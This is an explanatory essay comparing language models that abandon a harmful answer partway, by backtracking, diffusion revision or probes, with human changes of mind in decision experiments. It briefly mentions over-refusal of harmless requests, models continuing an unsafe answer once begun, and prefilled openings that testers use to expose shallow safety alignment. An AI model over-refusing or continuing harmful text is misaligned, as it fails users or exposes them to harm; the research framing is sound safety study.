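# How language models change course mid-response, compared with human changes of mind

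## What a change of mind is, in people and in language models

In research on decisions, a change of mind is the reversal of a choice after a person has begun to act on it. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, recorded such reversals in people's hand movements. They asked people to judge whether a noisy field of dots was drifting left or right, and to answer by moving a handle to a target on that side. Most movements went directly to a target, but on some trials the hand started toward one target, curved partway and ended at the other.

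A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can produce a written counterpart to a human change of mind. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two openly available models to abandon answers that had started badly. In their example, a model opens with "Here is a vile letter", writes a special marker meaning "reset", and then declines to help. The software around the model discards everything up to the marker, so the user receives only the refusal.

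In both people and language models, commitment is the point at which the decision-maker starts acting on one option, such as when a person's hand leaves its resting place or a model produces the first words of its answer. Any further likeness is an inference from two literatures that developed separately, and it may be superficial.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. At every step it processes the prompt together with all the text so far and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, which joins the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

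p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This scheme, called autoregressive generation, is the dominant one according to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental analysis of a rival scheme.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes each step as a causal chain in which the token history determines the model's state, the state determines the scores for possible next tokens, and the selection rule uses those scores to choose a token. Chance enters only at selection, and only if the rule samples from the scores instead of always taking the highest. Two runs of the same model with the same preceding tokens are in the same state, even if they go on to produce different text.

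This loop never deletes a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes a sampled token as "irrevocably appended" and notes that it conditions every later choice, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the text. A model that has begun a harmful answer can reverse course only by writing further tokens that break off from it. But Zhang and colleagues observe that models that have written a partly unsafe answer tend to continue in the same vein.

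The reset marker hides the abandoned text from the user, but the text stays in the model's context while the model writes the replacement. Zhang and colleagues think its presence can help make the second attempt safer.

Some newer models can replace tokens they have already written. A masked diffusion model begins with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order. Standard versions freeze each token once it is in place. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, trained such models to revise tokens too. At each step, the model selects some blanks to fill and some existing tokens to replace, and writes both at once. On 10,000 Sudoku puzzles, revision helped more when the models filled more cells per step. At one cell per step, the revising model solved 98.3% of puzzles and the best non-revising model solved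 98.1%. At 32 cells per step, the figures were 71.6% and 57.4%. The revising model also differed in how it learned which blanks to fill first, so revision may not account for the whole gap. In separate controlled analyses, delaying revision until later in the process raised accuracy and cut the number of changed tokens by more than half.

### Refusals, and what researchers can read inside a model

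A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Because models can over-refuse, a low rate of harmful answers proves little on its own. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone can make a model perfectly safe but useless by training it to refuse everything.

Generation depth is the number of tokens of the answer already written when a refusal begins. A refusal at depth zero comes before any harmful text, while one at depth 200 may follow several paragraphs of it. To study a given depth, testers can write the first part of the answer themselves, called a prefilled opening, and have the model continue from there. The model's state depends on the tokens and not on who wrote them, so it has no separate record that the opening came from outside, although the wording may reveal this. Prefilled openings expose shallow safety alignment, which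 is safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

Researchers study what happens before a refusal appears by examining the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes internally at each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as harmfulness, from that list. Researchers build one by collecting hidden states from texts with known labels and fitting a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum separates harmful from harmless. A probe that works well shows that the information is present, but not that the next token depends on it. To establish that, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

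A model's output alone is a poor guide to any inner commitment. In Shkolnikov's example, a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. Suppose the model always takes the top-scoring token until that question and samples only for the final answer. Every run is then in an identical state when the question arrives, yet the answers can differ, so no run had chosen its own number beforehand. By the same reasoning, if a model writes fifty tokens of a harmful answer, stops, and says it never intended to finish, the remark is no evidence of an earlier decision. Commitment therefore refers here to what the model has visibly begun to do, and any claim about an earlier inner choice needs evidence from the hidden states.

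### Evidence accumulation and the drift-diffusion model

Psychologists have a standard account of how people reach quick choices between two options. Evidence accumulation is the adding up of noisy pieces of evidence over time until there is enough to decide. The best-known version, the drift-diffusion model, fits in one line, given here in the notation of Srivastava, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models*:

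dx = μdt + σdW

Here x is the net evidence accumulated so far. It usually starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours one option (say, rightward motion) and falls when it favours the other. The decision comes when x first reaches one of two bounds, +B for right or −B for left.

The drift μ is the average speed at which the balance moves toward the correct side. The clearer the evidence, the higher the drift. The term σdW is the noise, a random push at every instant with an average of zero and a size set by σ. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains that because of this noise, the same person facing the same stimulus can take different times to answer and will sometimes answer wrongly.

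Raising the bound makes decisions slower, since the balance has further to travel. It also makes them more accurate, because drift and noise grow at different rates. After a time t the drift has contributed μt, while the typical size of the accumulated noise is only σ√t. Given longer, the signal pulls ahead, and only an unusually long run of misleading evidence can carry the balance to the wrong bound. For a balance that starts midway, Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the exact results:

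error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2μB/σ²))

mean decision time = (B/μ) × tanh(μB/σ²)

The function tanh climbs from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. Setting drift and noise both to 1 gives these values:

| Bound B | Error rate | Mean decision time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 |

This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it has diminishing returns. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 removes about ten percentage points of error. Raising it from 2 to 3 takes nearly as much extra time but removes only about one and a half points. Weaker evidence makes decisions both slower and less accurate. With a bound of 1, halving the drift raises the error rate to 27% and the mean time to 0.92.

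The error rate also depends on the starting point. If the balance begins halfway to the wrong bound, with drift, noise and bound all still at 1, the error rate rises from 12% to 36%, according to the formula that Srivastava, Feng and colleagues derive. Psychologists use a shifted starting point to represent a bias toward one response.

The model is well regarded partly because it is the continuous form of a statistical procedure that needs the fewest observations on average for any given error rate. People also seem able to adjust the bound, at least partly, when an experimenter asks them to be fast or careful. The model's record outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that applied accumulation models to braking, crossing, overtaking and other behaviour in traffic. In several comparisons, accumulation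 models did better than models with a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence, but they did not consistently beat other kinds of model. Most of the publications never tested a model on data other than those used to fit it.

The basic model cannot produce a change of mind, because the process ends when x reaches a bound. In the extension by Resulaj and colleagues, the brain keeps adding up evidence that it processes only after commitment (post-decision evidence). If the balance reaches a second threshold on the opposite side, called the change-of-mind bound, the choice reverses and the hand turns.

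### A proposed correspondence

The table below matches the parts of a reaching movement to the parts of an answer in progress. This matching is a proposal to be tested against the cases.

| | A reaching hand | An answer being written |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Noisy information about the dots, some of it processed only after the hand has left | The prompt plus the answer so far, including any harmful content in it |
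| Commitment | The hand starts toward one target | The first words comply or refuse |
| Reversal | The path bends to the other target | The answer breaks off into a refusal, or starts again |
| Confidence | The person's estimate that the choice is correct | A probability, read from the model's scores or hidden states, that the course taken is correct |
| Cost of reversal | Extra effort and time | Wasted tokens, delay, and harmful text that a reader may already have seen |

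The human column has fairly direct support. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues) extends the accumulation account to confidence, and *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews evidence that confidence also depends on processing after the choice. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) tested the claim in the cost row by varying physical effort in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*. The right-hand column is mostly conjecture, and parts of it already look doubtful.

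Evidence is one of the weaker matches between people and models. In the dot-motion task, a person's choice doesn't affect how the dots move. A model has the entire prompt before its first word, and everything added later is its own output, so its choice shapes the evidence that might overturn it. Harmful text it has already written may make the harm easier to detect, but also makes more of the same text likelier. The human case is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, eleven participants were told to respond only after the stimulus had vanished, and they still reversed in about 3% of trials. Most of those reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the stimulus ended, which is late for leftover sensory signals to explain them.

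The drift-diffusion model adds noise to the evidence as it accumulates toward the bound. According to Shkolnikov, a language model instead computes its token scores without randomness, and chance affects only which token is chosen. A model whose scores favour refusal can therefore still open with "Sure" by chance. If it refused a few words later, it would appear to have changed its mind, even though its scores might have favoured refusal all along.

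Srivastava and Leonard distinguish free response, in which people answer when they are ready, from interrogation, in which they must answer at a set time. Bounds at +B and −B apply to free response. An ordinary language model's situation is closer to interrogation, because it must produce its first token after a fixed amount of computation, even if its scores are nearly tied. A model that writes out reasoning before it answers has more freedom to delay.

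Whether a model's output can be reversed partway depends on whether the unit of comparison is a token or a whole answer. Resulaj and colleagues point out that an eye movement cannot change its target once launched, whereas a reach can. A single token resembles the eye movement, and a whole answer resembles the reach. A prefilled opening has no counterpart in an ordinary reaching task, because someone other than the model wrote it. One could treat it as a starting point shifted toward compliance, or as a push on the arm. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) applied mechanical perturbations in a reaching task to test whether deliberation continues after a movement begins.

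The closest thing to a literal bound in language models comes from diffusion models. At each position in the unfinished answer, the method in *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) totals the probabilities the model assigns to refusal words and, separately, to compliance words such as "sure" and "here". It fixes a refusal word in place if the refusal total passes a threshold and exceeds the compliance total, and if a refusal word is among the model's most likely candidates. The designers added this threshold to the decoding procedure, so it does not show whether training gives a model anything like a bound of its own.

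## The moving-dots experiment: people who turn their hand midway

Resulaj and colleagues needed a response slow enough for people to change their minds while making it. Their three participants held the handle of a robotic device and watched a patch of dots. Between 0% and 51.2% of the dots moved together to the left or right, while the rest moved at random. This percentage, called the motion strength, set the difficulty of the trial. Participants could watch for up to two seconds before pushing the handle toward a target 20 cm away on the matching side, and the push had to take about half a second. A mirror hid the arm, so a small circle on the screen showed the hand's position. Each participant did at least 500 practice trials, followed by 1,500 experimental trials.

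The dots vanished the moment the hand left its starting circle, but people sometimes turned their hand midway without seeing any more dots.

Deciding which bent paths count as a change of mind is partly a judgement call. The researchers counted a path if the hand swept out more than 0.1 square centimetres on the side away from its final target. They tested this criterion on 400 control trials in which every dot moved the same way, so nobody should have had a reason to turn. Two trials met the criterion, both obvious lapses. The criterion may miss some small reversals, but it seems to produce very few false ones.

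Most reversals corrected a mistake. Some changed a right answer to a wrong one, but all three participants were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. Corrections were most common at intermediate motion strengths. When the motion is faint, the late evidence is usually too weak to overturn a choice, and when the motion is strong, people rarely start out wrong. Three people are too few to show how much people in general differ, but each completed enough trials for a separate test of the model.

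### Evidence still on its way

There is something odd about these corrections. If people had the information to choose better, they should have used it the first time.

Resulaj and colleagues propose that the information behind the second choice was already in the brain but had not yet affected the first. Visual signals take time to reach the areas that weigh them, and a command takes time to reach the hand. In recordings from monkeys doing a version of the task with eye movements, these delays were about 220 and 80 milliseconds. For the three human participants, the fitted total was between 300 and 400 milliseconds. Since the dots stayed on until the hand moved, roughly the last third of a second of motion always came too late to affect the first choice but could still inform a second one.

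The researchers checked this against the dots. A display that drifts rightward on average has, by chance, extra leftward motion at some moments. The researchers filtered each trial's exact sequence of dots to measure the net motion at each instant, called motion energy. They then subtracted the average for trials with the same motion strength and direction, which left only the chance fluctuations. If fluctuations at a given moment influence people's choices, they should show up in the average over all trials that ended in the same choice.

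Fluctuations in the dots' motion during the first 150 milliseconds favoured the side that people first chose. Those in the last few hundred milliseconds before the movement had almost no bearing on the first choice, but on trials with a reversal they leaned toward the final target. The early effect counts against the explanation that the hand merely slipped at first, and the late effect counts against the explanation that people only went back over old evidence.

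In a further experiment, participants could not decide when to make their first choice. Three people, two of them from the main experiment, heard five evenly spaced beeps and had to start moving their hand on the fourth, between 0.2 and 2 seconds after the dots appeared. Early motion again drove the first choice, and late motion drove the reversals. When the viewing time was short, the reversals improved accuracy.

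### Two bounds and a deadline

In the model, late evidence keeps moving the balance after the first choice, but only until a deadline. If the balance has not swung back to the change-of-mind bound by then, the first choice stands. The fits gave each participant these values, with bounds in the model's units of evidence:

| Participant | Initial bound B | Swing needed to reverse | Swing divided by B | Share of the late period used |
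|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 13.2 | 23.3 | 1.77 | 100% |
| E | 12.4 | 18.4 | 1.48 | 68% |
| A | 13.0 | 25.5 | 1.96 | 100% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people reverse as soon as the balance of evidence returns to neutral. A ratio of 2 would mean that they wait until the evidence would have been enough to make them choose the other side in the first place. All three ratios fall between 1 and 2.

Accuracy alone would favour a simpler rule with no second bound, in which people wait for all the late evidence and then choose whichever side is ahead. Resulaj and colleagues tested this rule and rejected it because it predicted more reversals than people made and put them all at the end of the late period, whereas some people turned their hands earlier. Adding a change-of-mind bound improved the fit significantly for every participant. The researchers suspect that people hold out for stronger evidence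 because a late turn takes effort, an idea that later experiments tested directly.

They also tried a separate bound for confirming the first choice, and bounds that shrink with time, but one fixed change-of-mind bound and a deadline were enough. With those two extra numbers per person, the model accounted for 63–85% of the variation across motion strengths in how often people corrected errors, and 76–99% of the variation in how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

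### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show why reversals mostly help. Let the noise have a variance of 1 per step and the drift toward the correct side be μ = 0.2 per step. Put the initial bounds at ±10, allow T = 40 steps of late evidence, and require a swing of a = 12 units to reverse. The drift-diffusion formula for errors then gives the share of first choices that are wrong:

1 / (1 + exp(2μB)) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 1.8%

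The chance that the balance then swings back by a units within T steps follows from a standard formula for drifting random motion:

P(reverse) = Φ((μT − a)/√T) + exp(2μa) × Φ(−(μT + a)/√T)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The term before the plus sign covers cases in which the balance is beyond the change-of-mind bound when the evidence runs out. The rest covers cases in which it crossed that bound and then drifted back. After a wrong first choice the drift pushes toward reversal, so μ = +0.2. After a right one it pushes away, so μ = −0.2:

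after a wrong choice: Φ(−0.63) + e^4.8 × Φ(−3.16) ≈ 0.264 + 0.095 ≈ 36%

after a right choice: Φ(−3.16) + e^−4.8 × Φ(−0.63) ≈ 0.0008 + 0.0022 ≈ 0.3%

In 10,000 trials, then, about 180 first choices are wrong and the late evidence corrects 65 of them. It also spoils 29 of the 9,820 right ones, which leaves 144 errors. (The formula treats time as continuous. A simulation in whole steps would give somewhat fewer reversals.)

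Dividing the expected number of corrections by the expected number of spoiled answers gives a simple result:

corrections / spoiled answers = exp(2μ(a − B))

If a equals B, the ratio is 1 and reversing gains nothing, because a balance that has only returned to neutral favours neither side. Reversals help only if the bound lies beyond neutral, as it did for all three participants. In the example, the ratio is e^0.8, or about 2.2.

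A stricter bound makes each reversal more trustworthy but also rarer:

| Rule for reversing | Errors corrected | Right choices spoiled | Errors left per 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverse | 0% | 0% | 180 |
| After an 18-unit swing | 8% | 0.006% | 165 |
| After a 12-unit swing | 36% | 0.3% | 144 |
| Use all late evidence, no second bound | 38% | 0.2% | 134 |

With a 12-unit swing, the bounded rule produces about as many reversals as using all the evidence, but that swing is only 1.2 times the initial bound, which is laxer than any of the fitted values. With an 18-unit swing, which is close to participant S's ratio, using all the evidence would correct more than four times as many errors as the bounded rule does. People who behave like the bounded rule therefore lose some accuracy, presumably to make fewer and earlier turns.

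### Evidence from before the choice

In the model, whenever someone commits to the right, the balance is exactly +B, whether it rose steadily or fluctuated first. The model therefore predicts that, among first choices of equal accuracy, the evidence leading up to the choice is unrelated to whether a reversal follows.

Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information*, found that the evidence people see first affects whether they later change their minds. Their four participants pressed a key to show which of two flickering grey squares was brighter. The squares then stayed on screen for another 1.5 seconds, and participants could press the other key in that time. They reversed their choice on 24% of trials, raising their accuracy from 67% to 80%. The brightness of each square changed at random every 13 milliseconds, so the researchers could estimate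 how each frame affected the decisions. When the first frame strongly favoured the initial choice, people were less likely to reverse it, and slower when they did.

The 2009 data showed a hint of the same thing. On trials with a reversal, the early dots had supported the initial choice more weakly than usual, but there were too few such trials to establish much.

To fit their results, Turner and colleagues let the first frame bias the drift for about the next 1 to 1.5 seconds. A version in which the drift varied from trial to trial independently of the first frame predicted the opposite pattern. This seems to revise the 2009 model more than refute it. The first frame influenced reversals but was not the main influence, because evidence from 200 to 400 milliseconds after the squares appeared predicted them better than evidence from the first 200 milliseconds. Two of the four participants were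 co-authors. The effect might also be specific to simple brightness judgements, or to trials whose start people can anticipate.

### One running balance or two competing ones

Another result is harder to reconcile with the 2009 model, which tracks only net evidence. Under this model, nothing should change if both squares get brighter by the same amount.

Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual change-of-mind decisions are sensitive to absolute evidence magnitude*, tested this on 29 people. With brighter squares, first choices came 14 milliseconds sooner and were right 12.7 percentage points less often. Reversals came 36 milliseconds later, and people corrected fewer of their errors and changed more of their right answers to wrong ones. This is partly because a fixed difference is harder to see between two bright squares than between two dim ones, so a second experiment,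 with 30 people, held the ratio of the two brightnesses constant. The loss of accuracy shrank to 3 percentage points and the frequency of reversals no longer changed detectably, but reversals still came 42 milliseconds later. A model based only on differences has no obvious way to produce that delay.

One family of rival models represents the two options separately. Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, simulated 1,000 spiking neurons, including one pool for left and one for right. Each pool excites itself, and both excite a shared group of inhibitory neurons, so increased firing in one pool tends to suppress the other. Eventually the network settles into a stable state, called an attractor, in which one pool fires fast and the other slowly. The first pool to reach 44 spikes per second, with a lead of at least 10 over the other, sets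 the initial choice. If the other pool then reaches the same threshold with the same lead, the choice reverses. This can happen before the network settles into an attractor. After that, only an unusually large fluctuation can move it out.

The network reproduced the main results from 2009, although Albantakis and Deco tuned it by hand and it made slightly too many corrections. It also needed a particular amount of input common to both pools. With less, it rarely reversed, and with more, it reversed too often on hard trials and on many of them never settled.

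Because the network depends on common input, it predicts that more total input should produce more reversals of both kinds. *A neural circuit model of decision uncertainty and change-of-mind* (Atiya, Rañó and colleagues, 2019) describes a different network, which predicts fewer of both. The brightness experiments fit neither prediction. When total brightness increased but the brightness difference stayed fixed, people corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

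Turner and colleagues had the most success with a leaky competing accumulator, a model that keeps a running total of evidence for each option. Each total gradually loses old evidence and suppresses the other. A choice reverses if the losing total later reaches the ordinary threshold and overtakes the winning one. The model needs no change-of-mind bound or deadline, and unlike the modified diffusion models, it reproduced the slower reversals.

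To do so, the model needed its leak to roughly double when the squares were brighter, an assumption the researchers themselves describe as "somewhat arbitrary". In the experiment with a constant ratio, its overall fitting error was 0.46, against 0.23 for the better of two modified diffusion models. Its advantage there was that it got the direction of the effects right.

So the change-of-mind bound may not exist as a separate setting in the brain. In a competitive model, the winning option suppresses the losing one, which already makes it hard for the loser to recover. Someone fitting a model with a single balance of evidence to the resulting behaviour could easily interpret that difficulty as a second bound. The idea that processing continues after commitment is better supported, since all of these models share it.

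### Reversals after the evidence has run out

Even with that idea, it is unclear where the evidence for a reversal comes from. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, the dots always played for 800 milliseconds, and most reversals came too late to be explained by leftover sensory signals. Unlike those reported in 2009, they were most common after slow first responses.

Work following the 2009 experiment links reversals to haste. When Resulaj and colleagues asked two of their participants to slow down, first choices became more accurate and reversals rarer, as expected if the initial bounds were higher. Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, found that people who responded faster on average changed their minds more, and explained this by a lower threshold. This compares different people, not one person's fast and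 slow trials, so it does not strictly contradict the later result. Still, a slow start followed by a reversal looks more like lingering doubt than haste.

The model of the fixed-duration experiment works that way. It is a simplified form of the 2019 network, with an extra group of neurons that adds up the activity on both sides. The longer the two sides compete without a winner, the more active this group becomes, and it feeds equal excitation back to both. That can briefly draw the network into a neutral state, from which either side may win. The model reproduces the link between reversals and slow responses but exaggerates it, producing reversals only on slow trials, when people sometimes reversed after fast ones too. Participants did not report how sure they were, so their doubt is an assumption of the model. Participants did report their confidence in other experiments, which studied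 how it shifts after a choice.

### Reversals that nobody sees

A curved hand path shows only the changes of mind that happen after the hand starts moving. Researchers have looked in animals for earlier ones that aren't visible in behavior.

*Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind* (Kiani, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from two macaques, made with grids of 96 electrodes. The monkeys watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds, waited through a delay of unpredictable length, and then looked at one of two targets. In each of 15 sessions, the researchers trained a classifier, similar to a linear probe on a language model, to predict the monkey's choice from the activity of 100 to 250 units, each a neuron or a small cluster. Just before the signal to respond, the classifier was right 86% of the time, while predictions from a single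 unit were right 56% of the time on average.

On a minority of trials, the classifier's weighted sum changed sign partway through. The monkey might have changed its mind, or the sign change might have been noise. The unpredictable delays allowed a check, because a short trial and a long one are identical until the short one ends. If the classifier can predict the choice at the end of short trials, its reading at the same moment of a long trial should show, at least roughly, what the monkey would have chosen if asked then. The classifier's accuracy was 76% for the shortest delays and 87% for the longest.

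The sign changes also resembled human reversals. They were rarer when the motion was strong, went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and became less frequent as the delay went on. But Kiani and colleagues counted every change of sign, however small, and acknowledge that this includes some false alarms. About one reading in four was wrong at the shortest delays, so there may be quite a few false alarms.

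Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more directly in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*. They read the decision from monkeys' motor cortex as it formed and used the reading to control how long the stimulus lasted. Each reading used only 50 milliseconds of activity from 100 to 200 neurons, according to the researchers' earlier account of the project, the Simons Foundation's *A Step Toward Mind Reading* (2018). In one experiment, the system stopped the stimulus when the reading flipped from a likely left choice to a likely right one, which happened on 5 to 10% of trials. The monkey then had to answer, and the reading after the flip predicted its choice. This is better evidence than a flip found in the recordings afterwards, because the monkey had to act on its new state straight away.

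Similar reversals occur without a noisy stimulus. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, trained a decoder on trials with only one viable target and applied it to trials on which two monkeys could choose freely. Most free choices formed quickly and held. On some trials, motor cortex activity first matched one target and then the other, and on others no clear plan formed for a while.

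In *Stable choice coding during changes of mind*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues played rats clicks from two speakers and rewarded them for choosing the side that was clicking faster at the end. The faster side could switch without warning, so doing well required frequent changes of mind. The researchers used the clicks and the rats' choices to infer when each rat's provisional choice had flipped. Neurons in the frontal orienting fields, an area involved in preparing turns of the head and body, responded within 100 milliseconds of those moments. The evidence often did reverse, however, so the rats were mostly responding to real changes rather than correcting their own misreadings.

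How often flips appear also depends on which brain area researchers record. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* applied the same criterion for a flip to each area and found that flips were common in part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, but rare in the frontal orienting fields. A flip in one area is therefore weak evidence that the animal has changed its mind. By inference, the same caution applies to a linear probe that reads one part of a language model.

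### What the 2009 account leaves out

Resulaj and colleagues expect their mechanism to apply widely when people choose under time pressure, but they name several kinds of reversal that it can't explain. Some people see the motion correctly, forget which target goes with it, and then correct the mistake. Others remember something relevant after they have committed to a choice. Others change their values and so judge the same evidence by a new standard. Explaining these cases would require a model that can retrieve memories or apply a new criterion to a stored balance of evidence.

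The last two cases may matter most for the comparison with language models, though the 2009 paper does not make this inference. A model has no outside evidence still on its way when it starts writing, so if it switches from compliance to refusal other than by chance, the cause must be either its own text or a change in how it weighs the request.

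## Confidence that keeps changing after the choice

In the 2009 experiment, a bend in the hand's path showed that someone had switched sides. People can also become more or less sure without switching, and van den Berg and colleagues redesigned the task to record that too. They placed four targets at the corners of a 17 cm square, and participants started with their hand in the middle. The two left targets meant leftward motion and the two right targets meant rightward motion. On each side, one target was safe, earning one point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer. The other was risky, earning two points or losing three. Participants thus indicated both a direction and a level of confidence with a single reach, and could revise either by changing course. As before, the dots vanished when the hand left its starting place.

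The payoffs determine how sure someone should be before taking the risky target. If p is the probability of being right, the risky target pays more on average when

2p − 3(1 − p) > p − (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2/3.

Six people took part, and the researchers analysed data from four. They dropped one person who was still guessing after the first training session and another who chose the risky target on 95% of trials. One of the remaining four began choosing the risky target almost every time after about 5,000 trials, so they used only that person's first 5,000. The other three completed about 9,000 each.

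### Confidence as log-odds

The model treats the first choice as a race between two running totals, one for evidence that favours right over left and one for the reverse. The first total to reach its bound determines the choice. Both totals draw on the same dots, so they tend to move in opposite directions, but each also has its own noise. This noise is why the losing total is sometimes far behind and sometimes close when the winner reaches its bound, and a close race is a reason for doubt.

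Confidence in the model is the log-odds that the choice is correct:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at even odds and 0.69 at a probability of two-thirds. They depend on the gap between the two totals and on the time taken. Time matters because people don't know in advance how hard a trial is. A lead that took a long time to build probably came from weak motion, so it is less reliable.

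A simplified case with a single balance of evidence shows how much time can matter. Suppose the drift varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise σ is also 1. Someone whose balance stands at x after time t should then believe they are right with probability

p = Φ(x / √(t + 1))

A balance of 2 justifies 92% confidence after one unit of time, 81% after four units and 66% after 24 units. At that point, the safe target becomes the better bet.

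This explains the odd result that three of the four participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. Strong motion leads to fast responses, including wrong ones, and a fast response is usually a sign that the choice is correct. Versions of the model that based confidence on the gap alone or on time alone fitted every participant's data worse, and the version based on time alone fitted worst.

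The fitted thresholds for taking the risky target were 71%, 78%, 71% and 75%, all slightly more cautious than the ideal 67%. The model failed mainly on trials with no net motion, where it predicted more confidence than most participants showed.

### Small swings and large ones

After the hand starts moving, the totals in the model keep changing for another 235 to 395 milliseconds, depending on the participant. Random fluctuations in the dots' motion support this. The last few hundred milliseconds of motion had favoured people's first choice of direction when they moved from the safe target to the risky one, and the opposite direction when they moved from risky to safe. Late motion had favoured the opposite direction even more strongly when they changed their choice of direction.

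All four participants revised their confidence more often than their choice of direction. The table shows both rates and the fitted thresholds, converted from log-odds to the probability that the first choice is right.

| Participant | Trials with a change of confidence | Trials with a change of direction | High confidence at first | Low raised to high | High lowered to low | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
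| 1 | 6.3% | 3.9% | above 71% | above 84% | below 53% | below 44% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.7% | above 78% | above 93% | below 49% | below 42% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.7% | above 71% | above 88% | below 43% | below 39% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 4.0% | above 75% | above 87% | below 58% | below 49% |

All the participants resisted changing targets. Participant 1 would have chosen the risky target at the outset with 71% confidence, but needed 84% to switch to it after starting toward the safe one. Participants 2 and 3 kept heading for the risky target even when the evidence had turned slightly against their first choice, which lost them points on average. Van den Berg and colleagues, like Resulaj and colleagues, attribute this resistance partly to the effort of switching. Changes of direction require the largest swing in evidence against the first choice, which helps explain why they were rarer.

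On trials where participants made any kind of revision, they earned on average between 0.72 and 1.12 more points than they would have without revising.

### One process or two

Psychologists have long known that confidence and accuracy don't always match. For example, people who say they are guessing may still do better than chance. Some researchers conclude that the brain computes confidence separately from the choice. The four-target experiment suggests a simpler explanation for at least some of these cases. The same process produces both, but it runs longer before the confidence report because most experiments ask for confidence only after the choice. When van den Berg and colleagues paired each person's first choice of direction with their final confidence, that confidence distinguished right choices from wrong ones better than the first confidence report had, in 18 of 19 comparisons.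 An experimenter who saw only the later report might wrongly infer a separate process.

The rival account is still plausible. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, describe a second accumulation process that weighs "I was right" against "I was wrong" instead of left against right. It could take in clues that played no part in the original choice, such as a feeling of conflict or something newly remembered. In their simulations, this process was as good as a plain continuation of the first one at judging confidence and detecting errors, so behaviour alone may not show which account is correct.

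Some results suggest that choice and confidence are partly separate. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, showed 20 people sequences of tilted patterns and asked which of two categories each sequence came from. People first watched until they felt ready to answer. The researchers later replayed the same sequences, sometimes with four more patterns than the person had ever waited for. The extra patterns did not significantly improve the choices. According to the fitted model, people had stopped using new evidence for the choice but were still using it for their confidence.

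Studies of monkeys are consistent with a closer connection between choice and confidence. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, monkeys reported their choice and their confidence with a single eye movement, and their behaviour ruled out a model in which one judgement follows the other. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that, shortly before the response, neurons thought to support the accumulation of evidence also carried information about whether the choice was correct.

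In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from electrodes implanted in 21 patients with epilepsy. The patients used a computer mouse to give their judgements about moving dots, then rated their confidence. The dots stayed on screen while patients moved the mouse, and patients changed course on about 10% of trials. The researchers modelled the behaviour of 15 patients. For 13 of them, a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the choice fitted better than one in which accumulation stopped.

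The researchers looked for recording sites where activity rose after the dots appeared, and rose faster on trials with quicker decisions. In the regions of interest, 41 of the 102 sites that responded to the task met this test. At such sites in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, activity tracked confidence before the mouse moved but not afterwards. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, activity continued to track confidence after the decision. Simulations produced a similar contrast when accumulation stopped at the choice in one case and continued in the other.

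This could mean two processes, or one process whose results appear in different places at different times. The contrast is also uncertain, because no patient had enough responsive sites in both regions for a statistical comparison, and there were too few changes of mind to detect a reliable signal of them at the 41 sites alone. The early signal in the motor area may appear only because the researchers sorted trials by a confidence judgement that formed later, elsewhere in the brain, and not because the motor area computes confidence.

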